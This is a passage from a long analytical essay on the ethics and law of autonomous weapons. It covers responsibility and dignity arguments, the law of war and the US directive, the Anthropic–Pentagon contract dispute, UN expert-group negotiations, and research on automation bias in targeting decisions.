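The *commander* is a more obvious candidate. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place and is responsible if they do. Sparrow thinks the analogy between artillery and autonomous weapons fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's order no longer determines what it does. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can make decisions but cannot bear full moral responsibility for them.

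Simpson and Müller use this example to argue against him. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Giving a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it is itself a serious fault, as when someone lets a learner drive a car alone. This seems right, because a court that punished a commander for sending an unpredictable weapon into a town would be punishing a decision that the commander did control.

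Responsibility is harder to assign when a careful commander had good reason to trust the weapon. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", under which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Relatives of the dead would then know who had accepted responsibility, but signing a document does not make someone guilty of an act they could not have foreseen, so Sparrow's worry about unfair punishment still applies. Heyns also considered assigning responsibility in advance, as well as recording devices and a compulsory review of the footage after every lethal use. The recordings would probably help more, because they could show whether anyone had been careless.

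Sparrow argues that the *machine* cannot be held responsible, because punishment requires a being that can suffer. A machine that could suffer in a morally serious way would be a person, so sending it to war would still put a person at risk. Few of his critics dispute that present machines cannot be held responsible.

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, rejects Sparrow's framing of the problem. If the weapon is a moral agent, it bears responsibility itself. If it is not, responsibility lies with the people who knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to. If nobody could have known, the death was an accident like any other equipment failure. On the view Robillard favours, the machine decides nothing and only carries out procedures that people devised. It makes no moral difference whether those procedures are carried out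 by software or by an office full of workers.

His view fits simple weapons well. With a learned classifier, though, it is hard to say that people decided to attack lorries carrying pipes, since nobody knew that the software would mistake them for launchers. People decided to accept some number of mistakes without being able to foresee what kind they would be. A reader commenting on Robillard's post adds that even if someone is always responsible in principle, so many people may contribute to an attack that nobody can identify that person.

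Responsibility may also move to people better placed to bear it. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) counts it as an advantage that young soldiers would carry less of a war's moral burden, since an operator might be liable in one case and a contractor in another. This benefits the soldiers, provided that the contractor does answer for its share.

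### Why a fatal autopilot fault seems different

Even if Sparrow's argument succeeds, it does not distinguish automated targeting from automated landing. He writes that fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. His concern is with machines that act on something like their own beliefs and values, in ways their makers cannot predict. A drone that matches trucks to a stored profile is probably not such a machine. An autopilot that kept learning in service and developed its own ways of landing would come closer, even though it would not attack anyone.

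Fatal airline crashes do not always lead to an individual's conviction. American prosecutors charged a former Boeing pilot over the 737 MAX, but a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing had agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion, including compensation to airlines and to the families of the dead. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, requires airlines to compensate the families of passengers who die in accidents, up to a set amount, even if the airline was not at fault.

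These arrangements support the main claim of *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), that any accountability gap results from institutional choices, not the technology. Governments decided who would certify airliners, keep the records, investigate crashes and pay the victims' families. They could do much of this for weapons, though secrecy and fighting would make investigation harder.

The autopilot fault and Sparrow's example still differ in what people expect afterwards. After a crash that nobody intended, families want an explanation, compensation and the fault repaired in other aircraft. In Sparrow's example, the weapon deliberately kills people who had surrendered, and most people would also want someone to stand trial. The autopilot fault seems to leave no responsibility gap mainly because people don't expect anyone to stand trial for it. A weapon that mistakes a van for a launcher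 is closer to the autopilot fault than to Sparrow's example.

### Dignity

Heyns thought that a weapon might obey every legal rule and save lives on average, and still be wrong to use. His argument comes down to three premises:

1. Killing someone respects that person's dignity only if a human being has considered whether they should die.
2. When a weapon selects a human target by itself, nobody has considered that person.
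3. This failure of respect is serious enough to rule out the weapon even if it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers.

He noted that people let machines call the lines at sporting events but not judge court cases, which require value judgements. Robots assist in surgery, but they do not decide to kill. He said machines "lack morality and mortality". Peter Asaro, an American philosopher, makes a legal version of the argument. According to Sharkey, Asaro holds that the law of war needs interpretation in a way that the rules of chess do not, and therefore presupposes people who weigh the evidence and consider other readings of it.

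Sharkey also describes a German foundation's report that separates the attacker's duty to base a killing on human judgement from the target's right to appeal to an enemy's humanity, two ideas often combined under "dignity". A soldier about to shoot may notice that the man in front of him is terrified and lower his rifle, but a person targeted by a drone without a link to its operator has no one to appeal to.

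Many accepted weapons offer no such chance either. Gunners often cannot see the people their shells will hit, and whoever lays a mine does not know who will step on it. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later article by Sparrow, calls the supposed difference in respect between autonomous and widely accepted weapons "illusory". Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a machine or a human combatant kills a soldier.

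Mines are a poor counterexample, because Heyns and Sparrow condemn them for the same reason. Sparrow writes that nobody who uses them takes responsibility for who does and does not die. Artillery is a stronger counterexample. A defender of the dignity argument could reply that an officer who shells an observed trench has at least considered the people there as a group, at that place and time, whereas someone who launches a weapon to search a wide area for hours has not. But by that standard, the American gunners in Vietnam who fired at trails and crossroads where enemy soldiers might be would also stand condemned. The principle would then concern attacks on unknown people, whether or not a machine selects them.

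One can also dispute the claim that nobody has considered the victim. The commander approved a type of target and an area, and Robillard would say that the weapon merely applies this decision. Heyns could answer that a general rule is no substitute for judging each case, which is why courts hold trials even when a statute fixes the penalty. This answer is weaker for soldiers than for civilians, because the law of war normally lets an army attack enemy soldiers for belonging to the enemy's forces, without judging what each one has done. Civilians lose protection only through their own conduct, which someone has to assess.

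The need for individual judgement is even greater in policing, where officers are not allowed to kill people for belonging to a group. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) predicts that governments will use autonomous weapons in law enforcement as well as in war, and bases its case on human rights law, which applies in both.

The premise that dignity outweighs accuracy is the hardest to accept. In Danaher's example, insisting on the soldier would mean 15 more wrong attacks in every 100, and it is hard to argue that this protects the dignity of the people killed in them. Heyns nevertheless calls the wrongness of machine killing an overriding consideration, partly because people can show compassion beyond the legal minimum, while a machine built to meet that minimum cannot.

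Sharkey discusses critics who doubt that dignity can support such a strong conclusion. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher uses the word only for the basic rights of individuals, such as freedom from severe humiliation. He does not think a weapon violates these rights simply by being autonomous. An autonomous weapon might violate them by making civilians live in constant dread, but remotely piloted drones can do this too. Another critic, Saxton, observes that war generally compromises human dignity by sacrificing people to military objectives.

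A more modest claim is less vulnerable to these criticisms. The ICRC (2021) quotes its earlier conclusion that concerns about human agency, responsibility and dignity might rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people. For weapons aimed at objects, it would base the limits on the danger to human life. On this view, dignity is a strong reason against some uses of autonomous weapons, but not against autonomously shooting down a missile.

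### Acting for the right reasons

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) offers two objections meant to hold for any future weapon without also applying to driverless cars. The first is that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a list of rules, while a computer can only follow rules that someone has written. Philosophical Disquisitions replies that machine learning lets a computer derive its own principles from examples. The success of learned systems since 2015 has strengthened this reply, although learning to imitate moral judgements may not amount to making them.

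Purves and colleagues' second objection is that a machine cannot kill for the right reasons, because it cannot act for reasons at all. They ask the reader to imagine a racist who joins the army to kill members of a group he hates, but who only ever kills lawful targets. Most people would find something wrong with his conduct even though every killing is permissible in itself. Purves and colleagues think this is because killing in war has to be done for the right reasons.

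*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* replies that real soldiers sometimes act for bad reasons, and that a weapon that cannot do so may be preferable to troops who will probably but not certainly act well. The racist soldier is also an imperfect comparison. He troubles people partly because he may start killing unlawfully when nobody is watching, and a machine has no hatred to make it do this. Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both this objection and Sparrow's. If the machine is only an instrument, the reasons that matter are those of the people who use it.

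The objection does distinguish weapons from autopilots. An autopilot has no reasons for landing an aircraft, but this is acceptable because a safe landing, unlike a killing, needs no moral justification. However, this supports a demand that *someone* have a good reason for each death, which a commander may be able to satisfy without personally selecting the target.

### One ground crew, two kinds of accident

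Suppose four civilian mechanics are refuelling an aircraft at a military airstrip. In the first case, one of the army's own drones follows a false position reading while landing automatically and kills them. In the second, a drone of the same model is searching for rocket launchers nearby. It labels the mechanics' fuel truck as a launcher, attacks it and kills all four. Tests had shown that each function fails fatally once in 100,000 flights. The table adds two variations.

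| Case | Error | Who can answer for it | How the victims came to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic landing kills the mechanics | 1 in 100,000 flights | Designers, maintainers, the officer who ordered the flight | Nobody aimed at them |
| Automatic attack kills the mechanics | 1 in 100,000 flights | The same people, including an officer who authorised force | Software selected their truck |
| A pilot attacks the mechanics by mistake | 1 in 100,000 flights | The pilot and the officer who authorised force | A person selected their truck |
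| Automatic attack kills enemy mechanics in uniform, as intended | None | The officer who authorised force | Software selected their truck |

If the failure rates are equal, the argument from error gives no reason to treat the landing and the mistaken attack differently. In practice, there would be much better evidence for the landing failure rate. The army would discover this mistaken attack quickly because the victims were its own mechanics. If they had been civilians behind enemy lines, the army's records might still list them as the crew of a destroyed launcher.

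Responsibility is no easier to assign for the landing either. The officer who sent the armed drone knew that it would kill people if it worked, and therefore had to take more care than someone who ordered a supply flight. If the designers and maintainers had all done their jobs properly, it might be harder to find anyone to blame for the landing than for the attack.

Dignity seems to distinguish the cases because only the attack treated the mechanics as targets, but a pilot who makes the same mistake also treats them as targets. With a pilot involved, someone might have noticed their overalls or seen them wave, which is valuable because it could have prevented the error. If the error rates are equal, it is difficult to say what else the mechanics gained from having a person select their truck.

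The deaths of the enemy mechanics raise a different problem, because nothing went wrong. Simpson and Müller's tolerance level does not count them as failures, and the officer can answer for them. Only the arguments about dignity and right reasons still count against the software's role. Even if a weapon that attacks people fails no more often than a landing system, it kills people when it works, so somebody has to justify its successes as well as its failures. Before launch, the officer might be able to justify killing uniformed mechanics at an enemy airbase, but it would be much harder to justify killing people in a village whom the weapon had yet to find.

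## The law of war and the rules states have written

Lawyers also disagree about whether an officer can justify an attack before the weapon has found its target. Apart from the rules on mines, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so lawyers have to apply general rules that governments wrote with human attackers in mind.

### Who has to judge an attack

The legal argument for keeping these judgements with people has three premises:

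1. The law of war places the duties that govern an attack on the people who plan or decide upon it.
2. They can fulfil those duties only by making judgements about the particular circumstances.
3. Machines have no legal duties.

It follows that people must make these judgements and may not leave them to the weapon.

Additional Protocol I addresses its main precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and it defines a military objective partly by the advantage that attacking it offers "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it accepts that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions bind it. In 2019 the UN expert group adopted eleven guiding principles, including that people cannot transfer their responsibility to machines.

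The conclusion leaves open when people must judge and how much they may rely on machines. A commander who must verify a target may use software, just as a ship's captain who must keep a proper lookout may use radar. The argument rules out weapons that select their own targets only with the further premise that nobody can make an adequate judgement in advance.

The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine performs its part well enough. It treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. If someone activates a loitering weapon at noon and it destroys one launcher at two o'clock and another at three, both attacks began at noon. The commander therefore had to judge by noon that every strike the weapon might make,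 anywhere in its area, would be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

The ICRC gives two reasons for applying the rules on attacks from the moment a weapon is activated. First, states already treat the laying of a mine as the moment when several of these rules apply, which is a useful precedent. Second, people must make the legal assessment, and they have no further part once the weapon is active. The second reason is rather circular as a reply to someone who thinks software could make part of the assessment later, because it assumes that people must make it.

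The best-known defence of judging in advance is *Out of the Loop* (2013), by the American military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher. They argue that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has still decided to attack, only earlier than someone who aims a weapon at a particular target. Even a weapon that cannot recognise civilians may be lawful where there are none, such as in parts of the desert or open sea. They suggest that elsewhere, people could set a limit on civilian harm for each type of target before launch. Software would estimate the harm from each possible strike, much as American planners already do, and hold fire if the estimate exceeded the limit. They did not expect software to work out the value of a target by itself.

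Suppose the commander sets a limit of 0.5 expected civilian deaths for destroying a rocket launcher that threatens a city. Two hours after the weapon takes off, the enemy agrees to a ceasefire that begins at midnight. Destroying the launcher now offers much less military advantage, but the weapon still applies the old limit. The commander could lower it by radio, as Schmitt and Thurnher's proposal allows, if the link works.

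Changes on the ground cause a similar problem. If *q* is the chance that civilians move close to a given launcher in any hour, and the weapon may attack any of *n* launchers over *t* hours, the chance that no civilians approach any of them is

(1 − *q*)ⁿᵗ,

assuming that the sites and hours are independent. With *q* at 5 per cent, the chance is 95 per cent for one launcher over one hour and 74 per cent over six. For ten launchers it is 60 per cent over one hour and only 5 per cent over six. The law does not demand perfect foresight, but a commander who knew these figures could foresee that civilians would probably come near at least one of the ten sites.

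The Red Cross, like Schmitt and Thurnher, accepts that people can exercise the necessary judgement before launch. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), it told delegates that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. Schmitt and Thurnher would leave the limits largely to a reasonable commander under existing law, while the Red Cross wants states to agree on some of them. This difference matters little in practice for a gun that shoots down missiles at sea, but the Red Cross has the better case for a weapon that searches inhabited country for hours, because the commander would have to foresee too much.

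The ICRC is less convincing when it argues that a weapon is unlawful everywhere if its design prevents users from doing any one of three things with its output, namely understanding, predicting or explaining it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone explained how it worked, because they could predict what it would do. Testing can also let users predict what an unexplained weapon will do in conditions like those of the tests. The ICRC's objection is much stronger against a weapon that keeps learning after launch, because nobody has tested the version that attacks.

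### When navigation and sensing carry legal duties

Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Flying to a valley or photographing it is not an act of violence, so an officer who switches on an autopilot does not have to verify a target or weigh military advantage. The ICRC accordingly does not count a weapon as an autonomous weapon if its only autonomy is in functions such as navigation or locking on to a target someone has already defined.

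Some duties still apply to movement. The Protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations generally, which would cover an armoured vehicle driving itself through a market. The Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires states to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they make rules for military ones. People can do much of what these duties require in advance, for instance by testing the vehicle, limiting its speed and approving its route. Engineers can program a vehicle to stop for pedestrians without deciding whether any of them is a lawful target.

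Sensing matters legally when someone relies on it to attack. Suppose software labels a truck as a launcher during a surveillance flight. Nobody has a duty to verify the target if the label is only archived. But if an officer uses the label an hour later to approve a strike, it becomes part of the verification, and the officer has to consider how often such labels are wrong and whether the truck has moved. With an autonomous weapon, the label triggers the strike directly, so people have to consider how reliable such labels are before they activate the weapon.

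Better sensors can also increase what the law requires, because attackers must take the precautions that are *feasible*. A crew that sees a bus pull up beside the target must divert its missile if it still can, which would be impossible with an unguided shell. The Protocol also requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapon, so an army can't avoid the duty simply by choosing weapons without cameras.

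States that have joined the Protocol must review new weapons to determine whether international law would prohibit their use. A missile needs such a review, but a radar that happens to supply it with data ordinarily might not. In a post for EJIL: Talk!, Sari argues that the UN group's new description of an autonomous weapon could blur this distinction. Earlier drafts described weapons and "functionally integrated" components, which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. The adopted paragraph 25 requires only that the weapon and the component operate together.

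In a modern network, one drone may detect a truck, a computer elsewhere may classify it, and whichever launcher is closest may fire. The combination can change with each attack. Sari thinks a sensor might therefore need a weapons review merely because it could contribute to an autonomous attack. The group's chair said the new wording meant the same as the old. If Sari is right, the legal treatment of a sensor would depend on what else is connected to it. That makes some sense, but reviewers would find it hard to apply.

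### Which American weapons need senior review

DoDD 3000.09, the American directive on autonomy in weapons, also sets different rules for different functions. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each shot. The table shows which typical systems need the senior review that applies to most autonomous weapons.

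| System | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Missile that attacks only targets an operator has selected | Exempt |
| Supervised gun protecting a crewed ship or an occupied base from missiles | Exempt |
| Supervised weapon protecting an uncrewed vehicle from drones or missiles | Exempt |
| Autonomous jammer that interferes with equipment without lethal or physical force | Exempt |
| Loitering weapon that finds and attacks radars by itself | Required |
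| Sentry gun that selects people by itself, with or without a supervisor | Required |
| Unarmed surveillance drone | Outside the directive |
| Mine | Outside the directive |

The exemptions for supervised defence cover only weapons that target objects. The exemption for ships and bases also applies only to defence against attacks that leave little time to respond or involve many weapons at once. These are much the same conditions that made Phalanx acceptable.

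The directive does not apply to unguided munitions or to munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also does not apply to cyberspace capabilities (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Mines are excluded too, and the United States has dealt with them through separate policies, though the exclusion is odd if the aim is to regulate every weapon that selects its own targets.

During the review, officials must check that the design allows appropriate human judgement, that there are plans for realistic testing and that lawyers have examined the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but not the legal review. The directive specifies who must approve a risky weapon, and those officials determine how much human judgement is appropriate.

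The White House ordered an update to the directive in 2026, but the 2023 version still seems to be current. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published in May, describes it as last updated in 2023, and Sari (2026) still cited that version in August.

The department is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' drone programmes under a single headquarters. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

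Creating the command would not itself change which weapons need review. Despite the command's name, many of its drones may be remotely piloted or semi-autonomous and therefore exempt. But its mission is to build uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, so it may well press for waivers or a shorter review. The updated directive will probably matter more than the command's founding documents, which concern its organisation and purchasing powers.

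### Anthropic and the Department of War

Companies that supply AI can try to impose stricter limits by contract. In early 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was negotiating with the Department of Defense (by then using the name Department of War) to exclude their use for mass surveillance inside the United States and in fully autonomous weapons.

In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He did not object to partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable.

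The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote the same day that it did not want to use AI for weapons that operated without human involvement. He said it wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. When Anthropic refused, Hegseth announced he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. OpenAI reached an agreement that, according to the Lieber Institute, refers to the existing policy requirements for human control.

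According to these statements, neither side wanted to field a fully autonomous weapon run by Claude at the time. They disagreed about who should have the power to rule it out. A promise to use a model only lawfully does not exclude such weapons, because no American law bans them in general and the directive lets officials approve them. The department can also rewrite its directive on its own, but it needs the other party's consent to change a contract. Anthropic based its case on the risk of error and did not claim that a machine should never select a target, so by its own reasoning the restriction could end once models became reliable enough.

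### Britain, China and Russia

At the Geneva talks, the United States argues that existing law requires human judgement where it matters, and that a single standard could not suit both a defensive gun and a loitering weapon over a city. In March 2026 its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

Britain separates judgement from control. It told the expert group that a person must judge the expected effects of an attack, and that control measures, some governing people and others the machine, then put this judgement into practice. A software boundary around the valley could therefore count as control even with no one watching the weapon, provided someone had properly judged the boundary sufficient. Bangladesh worried that accepting indirect control might make human involvement "merely remote or procedural". That could happen if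 an officer simply accepted the manufacturer's default boundary.

*China* supports a ban in principle but defines the banned weapons very narrowly. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) lists five features from a Chinese working paper of 2022:

- The weapon is lethal.
- It is fully autonomous, so nobody can intervene.
- Nobody can terminate its operation.
- Its effects are indiscriminate.
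- It evolves in ways that people do not control.

The ban would cover only weapons with all five characteristics. An anti-personnel mine arguably has the first four but does not evolve, so even it would not be banned. Weapons outside the ban would need only "appropriate" human involvement. China says it will support negotiating a treaty "when conditions are ripe", meaning after states agree on definitions and scope.

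Russia opposes new restrictions more openly. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate said that existing law fully applies and that there are no convincing arguments for additional bans, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He called human control important but said each state should choose its forms and methods. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war causes.

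Russia and Britain both want flexibility, but their approaches would give other states different grounds for complaint. If states agree on a list of control measures, they can ask whether a particular weapon has them, whereas a state that chooses its own form of control can answer any criticism by saying that its method is sufficient. At the September meeting, Britain warmly welcomed the expert group's report and wanted a new mandate to build on it. China and Russia also welcomed the report, which suggests that its wording left each of them considerable flexibility.

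### Control measures in the UN report

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 listed limits on the type of target, where and how long the weapon operates, and the number of engagements. It also covered changes to the mission and switching the weapon off. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes similar measures in the draft that delegates considered in September, along with oversight by a responsible chain of command.

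Under such measures, the weapon over the valley might be allowed to attack only rocket launchers, within 20 square kilometres, for half an hour and no more than twice. Only a person could enlarge the area. The limit on engagements reduces the damage from a repeated error. If the software mistakes lorries carrying pipes for launchers, the weapon can destroy two of them but not a whole convoy. The ICRC asked delegates to restore the limit on engagements after the chair left it out of suggestions made during the final session.

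Delegates also argued over the order of words. Earlier drafts required "human judgement and control", which Israel thought could imply that a person must control the weapon continuously. The chair changed this to "control and human judgement". Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human, while Britain replied that people were only part of a broader set of controls. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation, because nobody could do this in the seconds available to an air defence system.

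Canada and the ICRC also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. Canada thought a state could choose among them to suit the circumstances and did not have to adopt them all. The ICRC regarded them as a minimum and pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration. The ICRC's position is more useful for preventing harm, because a state that was free to choose could adopt only the measures its weapons already had.

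The adopted report requires control and human judgement but omits several things that were in earlier texts. The table draws on Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), except the last row, which is from the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

| Subject | Earlier text | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable law | International law generally | Narrowed to international humanitarian law |
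| Ethics | Ethical considerations mentioned | Removed |
| Life cycle | Design and development mentioned | Removed |
| Technical qualities | Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Removed |
| Permitted targets | Only objects that are military by nature | Removed before the final session |

Losing the technical requirements matters because a commander can't judge a weapon's effects in advance without knowing how it is likely to behave. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement preserves part of the idea behind the technical requirements but gives testers less to measure.

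The restriction to objects that are military by nature would have been the most concrete limit in the text. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus carrying soldiers, which may be a lawful target during that journey but return to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A warship is very unlikely to switch to civilian use in that time. The ICRC also wanted a ban on weapons that target people, which the July draft did not contain. It wanted the ban partly because it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not endanger wounded or surrendering soldiers.

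### Türkiye's reading of the control measures

Shortly before the group adopted its report, Türkiye stated how it understood paragraph 36, on human control. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that part (d) does not rule out autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including navigation and self-protection. Türkiye also said that the report created no new legal obligations and did not require constant direct control. The chair agreed to record the statement, which does not make it the group's interpretation.

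Türkiye's reading is easy to accept for navigation. If a commander has approved a route and a search area, an aircraft that flies around a storm without leaving the area has not changed its mission. Self-protection covers a much wider range of actions, including turning away, jamming a radar and firing a missile at the radar's crew. Only the missile is certain to kill people if it works, and the commander would have to judge firing it as an attack. Treating self-protection like navigation could therefore let a weapon select targets as part of a supposedly routine safety function. The risk is smaller if the commander's parameters specify which threats the weapon may shoot at and where.

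### Two more years of talks

The November 2026 Review Conference had to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. According to a Stop Killer Robots count that Human Rights Watch cited in September, 70 of the convention's 128 parties supported negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so a single objection could block them.

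The conference instead agreed on 21 November that the expert group would "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. According to Jurist, governments will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, and Russia had argued that existing law was enough. The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted that it gave no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

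The group now has to work on an instrument, which it did not have to do before, but the states that blocked binding rules in 2026 can block them again in 2028. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 after failing to agree on a ban within this convention. They would probably have enough support, since 156 states backed a UN resolution in November 2025 calling for work on autonomous weapons to be completed. The United States and Russia voted against that resolution and China abstained, so a treaty made this way might bind many countries but not those three.

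## How automated sensing shapes the human decision to attack

A treaty on autonomous weapons might still allow states to use software that recommends targets to people. The UN expert group's description of autonomous weapons excludes a weapon if people have determined its specific target, and an officer who approves a name on a computer-generated list has arguably determined the target. Critics object that the officer has already handed over part of the decision, because software selected and ranked the names.

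### What a reviewer can add

An analyst who chooses among vehicles that software has marked may never look at the ones it left unmarked. The labels also affect how the analyst sees the marked vehicles. A blurred lorry carrying pipes looks more like a launcher to someone who has just read "launcher" above it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead an operator to act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can erode people's ability to control an AI system meaningfully. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

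A high rate of agreement does not prove automation bias. If software is right 95 per cent of the time, an analyst who approves 95 per cent of its labels may be checking them perfectly. The analyst's contribution depends on how differently they treat right and wrong labels. Let *e* be the proportion of labels that are wrong, *a* the proportion of right labels that the analyst approves and *b* the proportion of wrong labels that the analyst approves. Then

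proportion of approved targets that are wrong = *eb* / (*eb* + (1 − *e*)*a*).

The table uses invented reviewers and software that is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

| Reviewer | Right labels approved | Wrong labels approved | Approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Rejects one label in five at random | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Compares each label with a recent photograph | 95% | 20% | 2.3% |

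A reviewer who rejects labels at random reduces the number of attacks, which may look like scepticism, but doesn't change the proportion of attacks that result from the software's errors. This is true whenever *a* equals *b*. The objection therefore depends partly on what people do when the software is wrong, which psychologists have studied for decades.

### When the advice is wrong

In 1990 Crocoll and Coury asked volunteers to identify aircraft in a simulated air defence task and decide whether to engage them. Some volunteers received the software's assessment of what the aircraft was (status information), some received a recommendation about what to do, and some received both. All three improved performance when the software was right. When it was wrong, recommendations hurt performance more than status information alone. A likely reason is that someone who reads "probably hostile" still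 has to decide what to do, and may check other data first, while someone who reads "engage" can skip that step.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found a similar pattern among pilots. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can require opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is may make the problem worse. In the study, 27 pilots in three equal groups each flew 20 simulated approaches. One group had no aid, another had a display of the icing condition, and the third had a display of commands for responding to it. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, particularly if they had received commands.

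Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested automated aids in a simulated command post, where 18 participants matched enemy targets with friendly units that could fire at them. Some aids only organised the relevant information, while others ranked the possible pairings or recommended one. Reliable aids made people faster. When a generally reliable aid made a mistake, people's accuracy suffered more if it had recommended a decision than if it had only supplied information. When a less reliable aid made a mistake, accuracy fell with both kinds of help. The researchers advised that designers who could not guarantee reliable recommendations should let users inspect the raw data.

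All three experiments were among the 18 that Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined in a 2014 meta-analysis. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by how much was automated and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A score of +1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse.

| Performance on the main task | All experiments that measured it | Experiments comparing help with analysis and help with choosing an action |
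|---|---|---|
| While the automation worked | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| After the automation broke down | −0.34 | −0.90 |

More automation generally helped people while it worked and left them worse off when it failed. Both effects were larger in the six experiments that crossed the boundary between analysing information and choosing an action, which is where the four-stage model divides sensing from deciding. This supports treating the two kinds of delegation differently, but the figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. People also know they have to take over in a breakdown, whereas software that mislabels a truck seems to be working normally.

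Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss this meta-analysis, question more generally whether such data can be used to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they regard the behaviour of complex systems as essentially unpredictable. A targeting headquarters is more complex than a laboratory task, so the experiments are more useful for showing designers what can go wrong than for estimating how often it will.

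### Nine thousand civilians and 236 cadets

Later researchers used larger samples to study who is most likely to follow a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the suggestion was right.

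People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. This is plausible, but changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Participants also had good reason to listen to an adviser described as extensively tested, because they had averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, hardly better than guessing.

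In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found that people also followed a machine's advice when they were better at the task than it was. In their first experiment, 135 people each completed 12 trials of a simulated drone mission. In each trial, they saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking the place as enemy or civilian. One image reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

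Participants' initial identifications were right 72.1 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed 58.3 per cent of their identifications, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent. They did this even though the robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. The experiment was not meant to model real military targeting, and nobody was at risk. Still, it shows that giving a person the final decision can mean little if that person has no way to check the advice.

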